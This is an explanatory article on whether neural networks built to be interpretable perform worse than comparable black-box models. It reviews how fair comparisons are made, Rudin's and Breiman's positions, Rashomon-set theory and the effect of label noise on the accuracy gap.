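# Do neural networks built to be interpretable perform worse than comparable black boxes?

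## Interpretable-by-construction networks and how their cost is measured

Interpretable-by-construction neural networks have a prediction rule that contains a part people can read, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. Most neural networks have no such part, so although they may predict well, nobody can follow how they get from input to output. Lenders and hospitals often need reasons as well as good predictions. For banking, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, cite a handbook in which a US bank regulator tells examiners to check whether a bank's ratings of its AI models take explainability into account. Experiments can settle whether the readable part reduces a network's accuracy, and by how much, if they make the right comparisons.

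### Black boxes and readable rules

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For a loan application, the input is a list of features such as income, age and number of late payments. The first layer computes several weighted sums of these features and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and the last layer produces the prediction, either a number or a probability for each class. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on examples with known answers. The simplest network of this kind is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

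A neural network's calculation is hard to understand because it has so many steps, though no single step is hard. The unrestricted comparison network in *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) had ten hidden layers of 100 units each. That makes 90,000 weights between the hidden layers alone, and the effect of any one weight depends on the others. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses "black box" both for models whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand and for proprietary models. Only the first sense matters here, since a proprietary model may be simple.

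The boundary between interpretable-by-construction networks and black boxes is less sharp than the name suggests. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so even a black-box ReLU network applies a simple formula to any given input. It is hard to interpret because it has far too many of these formulas. On a toy problem with two features, Sudjianto and Zhang needed a penalty on the weights to reduce the number of non-trivial formulas to about ten.

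One response is to keep the black box and explain its predictions afterwards with a separate procedure, which is called post hoc explanation. LIME, a well-known example, runs the black box on many inputs close to the one in question and fits a small linear model to the outputs. SHAP, another, uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Both work on almost any model, but their explanations are approximations and may not match what the model computed. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that for consequential decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and design models that are interpretable from the start.

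A network that is interpretable by construction needs no second model to explain it. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) require such a network to produce its explanation together with its prediction and to be trainable end to end with ordinary gradient-based methods. They catalogue designs for images, text, graphs and tables, which go by many names, including "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design".

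Three kinds of built-in formula matter most for judging whether interpretability lowers performance. A locally linear network uses a deep network to compute a separate set of coefficients for each input, and its prediction is the weighted sum w₁(x)·x₁ + … + w_M(x)·x_M + w₀(x). *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2023) presents a model of this type, called IMN. An additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs, β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_K(x_K), possibly with some functions of feature pairs; the neural additive models of Agarwal and colleagues use single features only. The third kind solves a regression inside the network. *NeuralBeta* (Liu, Lin and Gopal, 2024) estimates a stock's beta, its sensitivity to market movements, with a network that assigns a weight to each past day and computes the corresponding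 weighted regression in its last layer.

These networks differ a good deal in how much of the model people can read. In an additive model, the graphs of the single-feature functions describe the prediction rule exactly and completely. In IMN, a person can read the coefficients, but the deep network that generated them is as opaque as any other. Liu and colleagues concede that their design has the same limitation, since a user can see which days counted but has no comparable view of why the network weighted them that way. The definition therefore requires only that the prediction rule *contain* a part people can read.

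### Capacity, scores and settings

A model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, and a built-in formula can narrow that range. For example, a purely additive model can't exactly represent the product of two features, because no sum of single-feature functions equals that product. But capacity is set before the model is trained, and users care about performance on new cases.

Researchers estimate that performance by splitting their data. They use *training* data to set the weights and *validation* data to choose between versions of the model, and keep the *test* data aside until the end. Typical proportions are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, according to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022). In cross-validation, researchers repeat the process so that each part of the data serves once as the test set. Scores on the training data are almost useless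 for estimating performance. When Kadra and colleagues ran a decision tree with default settings on a table of 1,000 credit applicants, it scored 1.000 on the training data, separating good from bad risks perfectly, but only 0.643 on the test data. Guessing would score 0.5.

That score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Test accuracy, strictly, is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly, and it is misleading when one class is rare. Agarwal and colleagues used a set of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were frauds, so a model that labelled every transaction legitimate would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. For this reason they scored their classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. They call this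 "AUC", but their figures are not comparable with AUROC values.

Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positive cases that it finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, giving rare and common classes equal weight. When the target is a number rather than a class, the usual measure is the root mean squared error, RMSE = √((1/N)·Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²), where yᵢ is the true value and ŷᵢ is the prediction. A lower RMSE is better, and it has the same unit as the target.

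Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the width of a layer or the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random to prevent overfitting). Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on the validation data. Liu and colleagues, for instance, chose from 36 combinations of four layer widths, three dropout rates and three lengths of price history.

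With these terms the performance cost of interpretability has a short definition:

cost = test performance of the black box − test performance of its interpretable counterpart.

If the black box reaches an AUROC of 0.90 and the interpretable network 0.88, the cost is 0.02. For RMSE, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed so that a positive cost always means the interpretable model did worse. The cost can also be negative if the restriction helps.

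### The choice of comparator

The definition leaves open which black box to compare against, and the choice can change the result completely. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, present a network that predicts from a weighted sum of learned features. They first train an ordinary MLP, then use a second small network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the MLP's last hidden layer as a dictionary of features, only some of which should be active for any one case. A rule-learning program then describes the features where it can, for example as "age below 20.5 and at most 24.5 working hours a week". The weighted sum is built into the network, but its terms are interpreted post hoc, as Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge.

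One of their seven datasets is Covertype (CO in their abbreviation), with 581,012 patches of land and the type of forest on each. The test scores on it are these:

| Model | Macro-F1 on CO | Difference from XNNTab |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.942 | +0.064 |
| XNNTab | 0.878 | – |
| MLP | 0.870 | −0.008 |
| Decision tree | 0.844 | −0.034 |
| Random forest | 0.838 | −0.040 |
| Logistic regression | 0.476 | −0.402 |

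XNNTab performs no worse than the ordinary MLP but much worse than XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Someone promoting the method could instead compare it with logistic regression and report a very large gain.

Both black-box comparisons are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. Someone willing to use any kind of model on this dataset loses 0.064 by choosing XNNTab over XGBoost. That loss does not measure the effect of the readable formula, because the plain MLP, which has no such formula, trails XGBoost by even more (0.072). On this dataset, the gap is between neural networks of this type and boosted trees. Isolating the formula's effect requires a same-family comparison, in which the two models differ only in the interpretable restriction.

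Even then, the lead of 0.008 deserves little weight. Elhadri and colleagues averaged over five splits of the data with one random seed, and the standard deviations across all their experiments ranged from 0.001 to 0.032. It is fair to say that the restriction caused no visible loss of performance, but the result is too weak to show that it helps.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a same-family comparison, the models should have the same backbone, data splits, tuning budget, use of ensembles and number of runs. Published comparisons vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

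The backbone is the main body of the network, to which the designer attaches the readable formula. Kadra and colleagues came close to the ideal comparison, because IMN is a slight modification of TabResNet, an existing network for tabular data, and they used TabResNet itself as the black box. Agarwal and colleagues also tested an unrestricted network to see how much accuracy their additive models lost, but its ten layers of 100 units had little in common with the small networks inside the additive models. A difference in scores may therefore reflect the depth and width of the networks as well as the ban on interactions between features.

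Data splits need to be identical because some test sets are easier than others. Besides their own baselines, Elhadri and colleagues list scores for several recent black-box networks, copied from papers that used a single split and 15 random seeds. They acknowledge the mismatch, which means small differences in that list are not evidence of how interpretability affects performance.

Researchers can easily favour their own model in tuning without intending to. IMN and TabResNet each had 100 trials or one day of computing time, whichever ran out first. The search ranges were the same except for one penalty on the generated coefficients, which TabResNet lacks. In *TabArena*, a large benchmark for tabular models, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier benchmarks and found limits ranging from 1 to 1,000 configurations per model. In their own benchmark, they gave nearly every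 model its default settings plus 200 random configurations.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several trained models, which can change how models rank. In the results of Erickson and colleagues, the top three models were ensembles of their own tuned configurations, and without ensembling all three would have fallen below the fourth-placed model, a boosted-tree method called CatBoost. Using one fixed validation set instead of cross-validation also made every model look worse than it was and favoured models that already contain an ensemble. If a study ensembles its interpretable network but not the black box, the benefit of averaging will look like a benefit of interpretability. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using ensembles of 20 for both their additive models and their unrestricted networks.

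The number of runs matters because chance affects training. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists the data split, the initial weights, dropout and the hyperparameter search among the sources of variation, and recommends varying as many of them as possible between runs. Repeating the search often takes too much computation, but a study that runs it only once reaches a less reliable conclusion. Erickson and colleagues tested each model on 30 splits of each small dataset and nine splits of each larger one, where chance affects the results less.

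### "No significant difference"

Many papers on interpretable networks report no significant difference between their model and the black box. This does not prove that interpretability does not reduce performance, though readers tend to take it that way. A significance test computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the two models were equally good. A low p-value is evidence against equality, but a high one may mean either that the models are equal or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

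In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) show how much statistical significance depends on the amount of data. They compared two simple classifiers on a hepatitis dataset. With 15 of their 100 cross-validation results, the p-value was 0.077, above the customary significance threshold of 0.05. With all 100 it was 0.048, so the difference became "significant", although it was smaller than one percentage point and of no practical interest. On two other datasets they obtained nearly the same p-values, 0.622 and 0.598, but the measured differences clustered closely around zero in the first and scattered more widely in the second. Only the first looks like evidence that the classifiers perform alike, which cannot be seen from the p-values.

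Kadra and colleagues ranked IMN, TabResNet and several other methods on each dataset, tested the differences between average ranks, and found no significant difference between IMN and TabResNet. But Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, proved that whether two algorithms differ significantly in this type of test can depend on which other algorithms are included. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

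Showing that two models perform alike requires an equivalence test. As *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) explains, such a test starts from the hypothesis that the difference exceeds some threshold of practical irrelevance, and rejects it only if the data are strong enough. The Bayesian version computes the probability that the difference lies within the threshold, which Benavoli and colleagues set at one percentage point for classification accuracy. The choice of threshold is a judgement that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kadra and colleagues tested for a difference, not for equivalence, so their scores on the individual datasets are a better guide than the test result to how much performance IMN loses.

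## The case that interpretable structure costs accuracy

The main reason to expect interpretable networks to perform worse is mathematical. Building a formula into a network can rule out functions it could otherwise have learned, and the best function that remains can't be better than the best one in the original set. Supporters of this view also expect the gap in performance to grow with the amount of data, and they cite a long record of simple models performing worse than complicated ones.

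### The subset argument

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give the argument in a general form. They don't try to define interpretability. They assume only that someone can sort the models in a class H into interpretable ones and the rest, and they call the interpretable subset H_I. If H contains neural networks of various depths, for example, H_I might be the networks with no hidden layer, which are plain linear models. Each model h has a risk R(h), the probability that it misclassifies a new case. Then

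min R(h) over all h in H ≤ min R(h) over all h in H_I.

The best interpretable model is in H, so the best model in H must be at least as good.

The approximation error of a model class is the lowest risk that any model in the class achieves. It depends on the class and the problem, not on the amount of training data. The inequality therefore means that restricting the class can raise the approximation error but can't lower it.

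The increase can be large even with only two features. Suppose a case is positive when exactly one of two yes/no features is true, and all four combinations of the features are equally common. A network that can combine the features gets every case right. An additive model gives each feature a score and compares the total with a threshold, and no choice of scores gets more than three of the four combinations right. Its approximation error is therefore 0.25, against zero for the larger class. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, these errors become 0.30 and 0.10, because no model can predict which labels are wrong.

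The argument holds only if the interpretable models are a subset of the larger class, as they are in an ideal same-family comparison. It doesn't apply to the gap between XNNTab and XGBoost on the Covertype data, because neither class contains the other.

### Why large datasets should expose the cost

Restricting a model class can reduce estimation error, the extra error that comes from choosing a model with limited data, but this advantage fades as data accumulate. Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard bound for the model that fits the training data best. Leaving aside a term for the level of confidence, its estimation error is at most of the order of √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of the class's capacity. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the models in the class can label in every possible way. Four times as much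 data halves the bound, while the approximation error stays the same. With enough data, the accuracy loss approaches the difference between the approximation errors of the restricted and unrestricted classes.

This prediction is testable. It also means that matching a black box on a small dataset is weak evidence against the view that interpretable structure reduces accuracy, since an interpretable network that does as well on 500 patients could still be clearly less accurate on 500,000.

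In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) similarly concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, but progress levels off and a method that scales better overtakes the knowledge-based one. Massive search defeated the chess champion Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game, and the same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning, with even less built-in knowledge, later did better still.

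It's debatable how far this applies to built-in formulas. Sutton was writing about knowledge of a domain, such as chess strategy, and a weighted sum contains none. An additive formula is closer to what he criticized, because it builds in the assumption that features act separately, and a large dataset may contain evidence that they don't. But chess and Go programs can generate their own training games, whereas a bank can't get more data on defaulted loans by adding computing power. Some built-in restrictions also evidently still work well at scale. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, notably convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

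### Breiman, Caruana and the DARPA chart

The belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability predates the current success of deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, contrasted statisticians, who fitted simple models of how nature produces data, with a newer community that judged algorithms by how well they predict. He thought accuracy and simplicity conflicted, and called this the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while random forests, in which perhaps 100 trees vote on each case, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

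Breiman supported the grades by comparing forests with single trees on ten datasets, and the single tree had the higher test error on all of them. The difference was small on a diabetes dataset (25.3 per cent against 24.2) but large on a dataset of letters (12.4 per cent against 3.4). The single tree's error was between 1.05 and 2.04 times the forest's on the five smaller datasets, and between 1.6 and 8.9 times on the five larger ones. This fits the argument from scale, although the larger datasets also posed different kinds of problem, such as reading handwritten digits.

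This looks close to a same-family comparison, since a single tree is a forest of one. Its weak point is that Breiman built his single trees with CART, a 1984 algorithm that picks splits by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) objects that he treated the performance of CART as the performance of decision trees in general. She writes that newer algorithms find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Some of the gap Breiman found may therefore come from CART rather than from the restriction to one tree.

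Caruana, Lou and colleagues wrote in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that "often a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". They classed boosted trees, random forests and neural networks as accurate, and logistic regression and single decision trees as intelligible. Dziugaite and colleagues quote the remark to show how widespread belief in the trade-off is. But the remark is poor evidence today that interpretability reduces accuracy. When Caruana repeated it in a 2016 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, he added that his group's additive models were often as accurate as unrestricted ones. A slide from his *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) describes the trade-off as "No Longer True for Tabular Data".

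The best-known illustration of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In August 2016 it invited proposals for a research programme on explainable AI. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), refers to "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. It argues that interpretable models deserve funding even if they perform less than optimally. The next day the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), gave a presentation of the same title, which included a chart plotting prediction accuracy against explainability. The chart places more than a dozen techniques between deep learning and decision trees, and the more accurate ones are generally harder to explain.

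Rudin objected that no data had produced this figure and that its axes had no units. DARPA's side hardly disputes this. Gunning's slides carry the label "notional", and Gunning and Aha's 2019 article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, calls the chart "a notional graph". Rudin also asked whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She added that anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse.

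Rudin also objects that the chart appears to assume a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at a model's results, find errors in the data, correct them and train again. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger improvements, and the most accurate models she and her colleagues found were sparse. In her 2021 slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin also questioned the assumption of a fixed evaluation metric and warned that reported scores can mislead, because adding obvious cases to a dataset inflates them.

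These objections are enough to dismiss the chart as evidence, but they don't refute the subset argument, which doesn't rely on the chart. The grid project shows that a readable model can help people improve their data, but they can then train a black box on the cleaned data too, and the inequality still applies to that comparison.

### Recent defenders

The view still had defenders in 2025 and 2026, although they didn't all mean the same thing by it. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), comes closest to the DARPA chart. It says that more explainable families of models are generally less accurate, and that simple models do worst on complex tasks. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that interpretable models are fundamentally limited in expressivity, or capacity. It advises physicists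 to use the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the problem. That advice makes sense only if some problems don't need the lost capacity.

Some recent evidence concerns models of the same family. The benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that adding polynomial terms to a linear model raised its accuracy but left far more terms to read. Among neural networks, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) discusses self-explaining networks, which learn their own concepts and predict from them. Training penalises these networks if their concepts react too strongly to small changes in the input. The penalty makes the concepts easier to interpret but reduces task performance. Performance can fall even if the network's formula excludes no functions, because the penalty steers training away from some of them.

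Other authors take the cost for granted. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating kidneys from deceased donors, calls it "well-known that interpretability comes at a cost" and measures a gap it describes as modest. The black box was XGBoost, which uses decision trees rather than a neural network, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones nobody can explain. According to the "Complexity Gap Theorem", a related 2025 result that the paper discusses, any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The theorem is about explaining a model that already exists, so it supports Rudin's case against post hoc explanation at least as much as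 it supports the view that interpretable structure reduces accuracy.

### The size of the gap and the search for the best model

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, describe the trade-off as contentious and report that its critics consider it theoretically sound but seldom observed in practice. That position is consistent, because the "≤" in the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and the proof does not establish how far apart they are. The two-feature example produced a gap of 0.25 because additive models handle its target badly. If the outcome had depended on only one of the features, the same restriction would not have reduced accuracy. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, goes further than most critics and calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design".

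The inequality also compares the best model in each class, and training may find neither, which can count against interpretable models. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the restriction leaves the approximation error at zero but makes a good model hard to find. The interpretable models are rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of yes/no conditions that must all hold. A lender might approve applicants who have a high income and no late payments, or who meet every condition on either of two other lists. Even when a perfect rule of this form exists, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good one unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

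The problem can be solved in a reasonable time if the answer may take a less readable form. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of short clauses, each of the form "u or v or w", that must all be true. A program can create a feature for every possible clause and then easily learn which ones to keep. With 20 original features there are 40³ = 64,000 clauses, counting each feature and its negation, and the learned list may be far too long to follow. This method also needs more data than a direct search for the short rule would. Decision trees can present a milder version of the same computational difficulty. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, an algorithm that searches for optimal sparse trees took up to a hundred times as long as an ordinary tree algorithm.

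Gradient-based training has no general guarantee of finding a deep network's best weights, so a restricted network that is easier to train may outperform an unrestricted one that could represent the same function.

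## The case that it need not cost accuracy

Those who doubt the trade-off accept the subset argument, but argue that on many real problems the best interpretable model is about as accurate as the best model of any kind. They add that an interpretable model can do better when data are limited. Rudin made the best-known statement of this view, and she and her colleagues have since tried to explain mathematically why it should hold.

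### Rudin's argument about structured data

In her article against explaining black boxes, Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though she doesn't claim that interpretable models always match black boxes. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or number of previous arrests. On such data, after preprocessing, she often sees no significant difference between deep networks, boosted trees or random forests and much simpler models such as logistic regression or short lists of if-then rules. The choice of algorithm matters a great deal for images and sound, because a raw input such as a single pixel means very little and the network has to build its own features.

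One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. But COMPAS is a poor proxy for a neural network, because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. She also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones, and these are more relevant.

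Rudin also suspects that published performance gaps between algorithms are inflated. Reviewers tend to reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to pick favourable datasets and to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. She adds that tuning a single algorithm can change its score more than switching to another algorithm does. Her concern is fair, but it applies equally to researchers who want to show that their interpretable network matches a black box.

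Rudin also argues that people who can read a model can use it to find mistakes in the data. She recalled in 2025 that when her team worked on New York's electrical grid, they could show their logistic regression models to the power engineers, whose comments helped them correct the dataset and refine the problem. In medicine, she cites a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identifies the equipment and not the patient's condition. Such a network can score well on test images from the same hospitals but fail when the equipment changes. A same-family comparison on a fixed dataset can't measure the benefit of finding such mistakes, because both models learn from the same flawed data.

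Early evidence for Rudin's view comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and wrote a comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. All of Hoadley's models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test data, and adjustments for interactions didn't help. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. Her group's additive model later performed about as well as black boxes in a credit-scoring contest. However, Hoadley's result comes from only one dataset, and a network from 2001 or earlier is a weak baseline by current standards.

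### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin's explanation starts from something Breiman himself noticed, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set of a model class F contains every model whose training error is close to the lowest in the class:

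R(θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂(f) is the training error of model f, f̂ is the model with the lowest training error, and θ is the tolerance. Setting θ = 0.01 allows one extra mistake per hundred cases.

The argument is that a finite dataset isn't enough to identify one best model, so the Rashomon set (the models with close to the best accuracy) is often large, and its members make different predictions. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a function that some simple model approximates closely. That simple model will be nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

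Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this argument into theorems about a simple class of models, F₁, inside a complex class, F₂. The first theorem assumes that at least one simple model has an error on new cases within γ of the best complex model's. If so, the lowest training error in F₁ differs from the best complex model's error on new cases by at most about γ, plus terms that shrink as the data grow. An analyst who searches only the simple class therefore loses little accuracy. But Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns errors on unseen cases.

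They then ask how likely the assumption is to hold if the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If F₂ contains 100,000 models and 1 per cent of them are good, a random sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the sample must contain 5,156. They call this set-up artificial, and it could mislead badly for built-in formulas. Additive models, for instance, all lack interactions, so if every good model needs an interaction, no additive model will be good, however many there are.

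Another theorem uses geometry instead of chance. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, and that a model's loss changes by at most K times the distance moved. If the Rashomon set is packed with balls of radius δ that don't overlap, each ball contains a simple model, so a larger set contains more of them. But the first assumption already guarantees that the best complex model has a simple model within δ, and by the second assumption, that simple model's loss is at most Kδ higher. A large Rashomon set only adds more simple models of this kind. The two sides disagree about whether a particular built-in formula satisfies the first assumption.

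To test the theory on real data, Semenova and colleagues ran logistic regression, the tree algorithm CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 public datasets. They measured the size of each Rashomon set as the share of all decision trees of depth seven that came within five percentage points of the lowest error, which they estimated by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. On the datasets with the largest shares, all five algorithms performed within about five points of one another. The algorithms sometimes performed similarly when the share was small, too.

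These results support the theory only loosely. Even the "large" shares amounted to about one tree in 10³⁹, and none of the five algorithms was a neural network. A simple model that lost three points of accuracy would also still count as performing similarly, which is a wide tolerance for this debate.

The experiments led to a rule of thumb that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends. An analyst runs several very different algorithms, and if they score about the same, it is probably worth searching for a simple model. If logistic regression is one of them, it may already be that model.

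Models with nearly equal accuracy don't always include a simple one. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), the best model of Californian house prices had a mean squared error of 0.200. Sixteen models came within 15 per cent of that, and all of them used boosting. On a wine-quality dataset, the corresponding 27 models were all boosted trees, random forests or close relatives of random forests. But both sets contain only models the researchers trained, so there may be a good simple model they didn't try.

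### Why noisy outcomes might favour simple models

The theory described so far doesn't explain why Rashomon sets should be large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes their size to randomness in the outcomes. For example, two people with identical records may leave prison on the same day, and only one may be arrested again. No model can predict which one from their records.

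Their explanation has four steps. First, noise makes a model's measured error more variable. If a model is wrong with probability p and random noise flips a share ρ of the labels, its error becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. With p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.20, the error rises to 0.26, and the variance of the loss, which is the error times one minus the error, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

The second step is that higher variance allows a wider gap between training error and test error. In the third, the analyst notices this gap during cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four datasets, and the trees selected through cross-validation became shallower as the noise increased. The last step is that good models make up a larger share of a simple class than of a complex one, which they confirmed for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets.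 The analyst may then be able to find a good model that is even simpler.

In a separate experiment, they flipped up to 25 per cent of the labels in 12 datasets and counted all the near-optimal trees of depth four, repeating this 25 times at each noise level. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. They concede that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like this one rather than on tight mathematical bounds.

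The formula for the noisy error also shows what noise does to the cost of interpretability. If two models have errors p₁ and p₂ without noise, the difference between them with noise is

(1 − 2ρ)(p₁ − p₂).

Flipping a tenth of the labels therefore shrinks every accuracy gap by a fifth, so the additive model's disadvantage fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in the example where a case is positive if exactly one of two features is true. Because noise brings the models' accuracies closer together, more models fall within a fixed tolerance and the remaining differences are harder to detect. But random flips remove a gap entirely only if they make the labels pure chance.

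By that standard, Rudin overstates her case when she writes in 2025 that the trade-off "does not exist in the presence of noisy outcomes". Elsewhere in the article she adds that simple functions must be able to represent the complex ones well enough. The two-feature example doesn't meet that condition, and its trade-off remains despite the noise.

According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), label noise obliges the analyst to use a simpler model even if a complex process generated the data. But a simpler model isn't necessarily a readable one. The analyst could choose an additive model, or could put a heavier penalty on the weights of an ordinary neural network, which may reduce overfitting just as well but leaves the network a black box.

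Rudin's 2025 version of the claim is in some ways narrower than her original. She limits it to noisy problems and accepts that complex networks dominate computer vision and language, where the labels are nearly free of noise (a picture of a chair always shows a chair). She uses "simple" broadly, to mean any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and optimised decision trees. She thinks plain linear models are often too simple. In criminal justice, for example, risk should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't represent.

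Two results from 2026 fit this account poorly. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models that differ only in random parts of training, such as the initial weights or the order of the data. On easy image datasets such as Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), almost any tolerance was enough to count every model as equally good. Large groups of equally good models can therefore arise on image tasks, which Rudin counts as non-noisy, and nothing guarantees that any of these models is readable.

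The other result comes from kidney allocation. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, a system that decided 93.5 per cent of cases with interpretable rules had an average decision cost 9.1 per cent higher than XGBoost's. Most of the increase came from kidneys for which the rules gave less certain answers, and XGBoost also performed poorly on these. If unpredictability alone closed the gap between simple and complex models, the gap should have been smallest for these kidneys, although a case can be hard for reasons other than noise. When Rudin wrote her original article, she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Kidney allocation may be a partial exception, depending on how much a 9.1 per cent increase matters to the people making the decisions.

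### When a restriction hurts, helps or does neither

Dziugaite and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views by splitting a trained model's error into approximation error and estimation error. Restricting a model to make it interpretable can raise its approximation error but often lowers its estimation error, so the effect on accuracy depends on which change is larger.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the best possible black box is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the best possible restricted model 12 per cent.

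| Sample | Model | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Black box | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| Small | Restricted | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| Large | Black box | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Large | Restricted | 12% | 0.2% | 12.2% |

The restriction adds two points of approximation error whatever the sample size. On the small sample it reduces estimation error by four points, so the restricted model's total error is two points lower. On the large sample it reduces estimation error by only 0.3 points, so the restricted model's total error is 1.7 points higher. The models perform equally well when the reduction is exactly two points. Researchers with different amounts of data could therefore compare the same two types of model and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

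Even with plenty of data, a restriction can make no visible difference if the larger class contains nothing much better than the best interpretable model. The restriction then adds little approximation error, and there is little estimation error for it to reduce. The Rashomon argument amounts to the claim that the added approximation error is often small for noisy tabular data. If this is right, the restricted model keeps its advantage on small samples and loses almost nothing on large ones.

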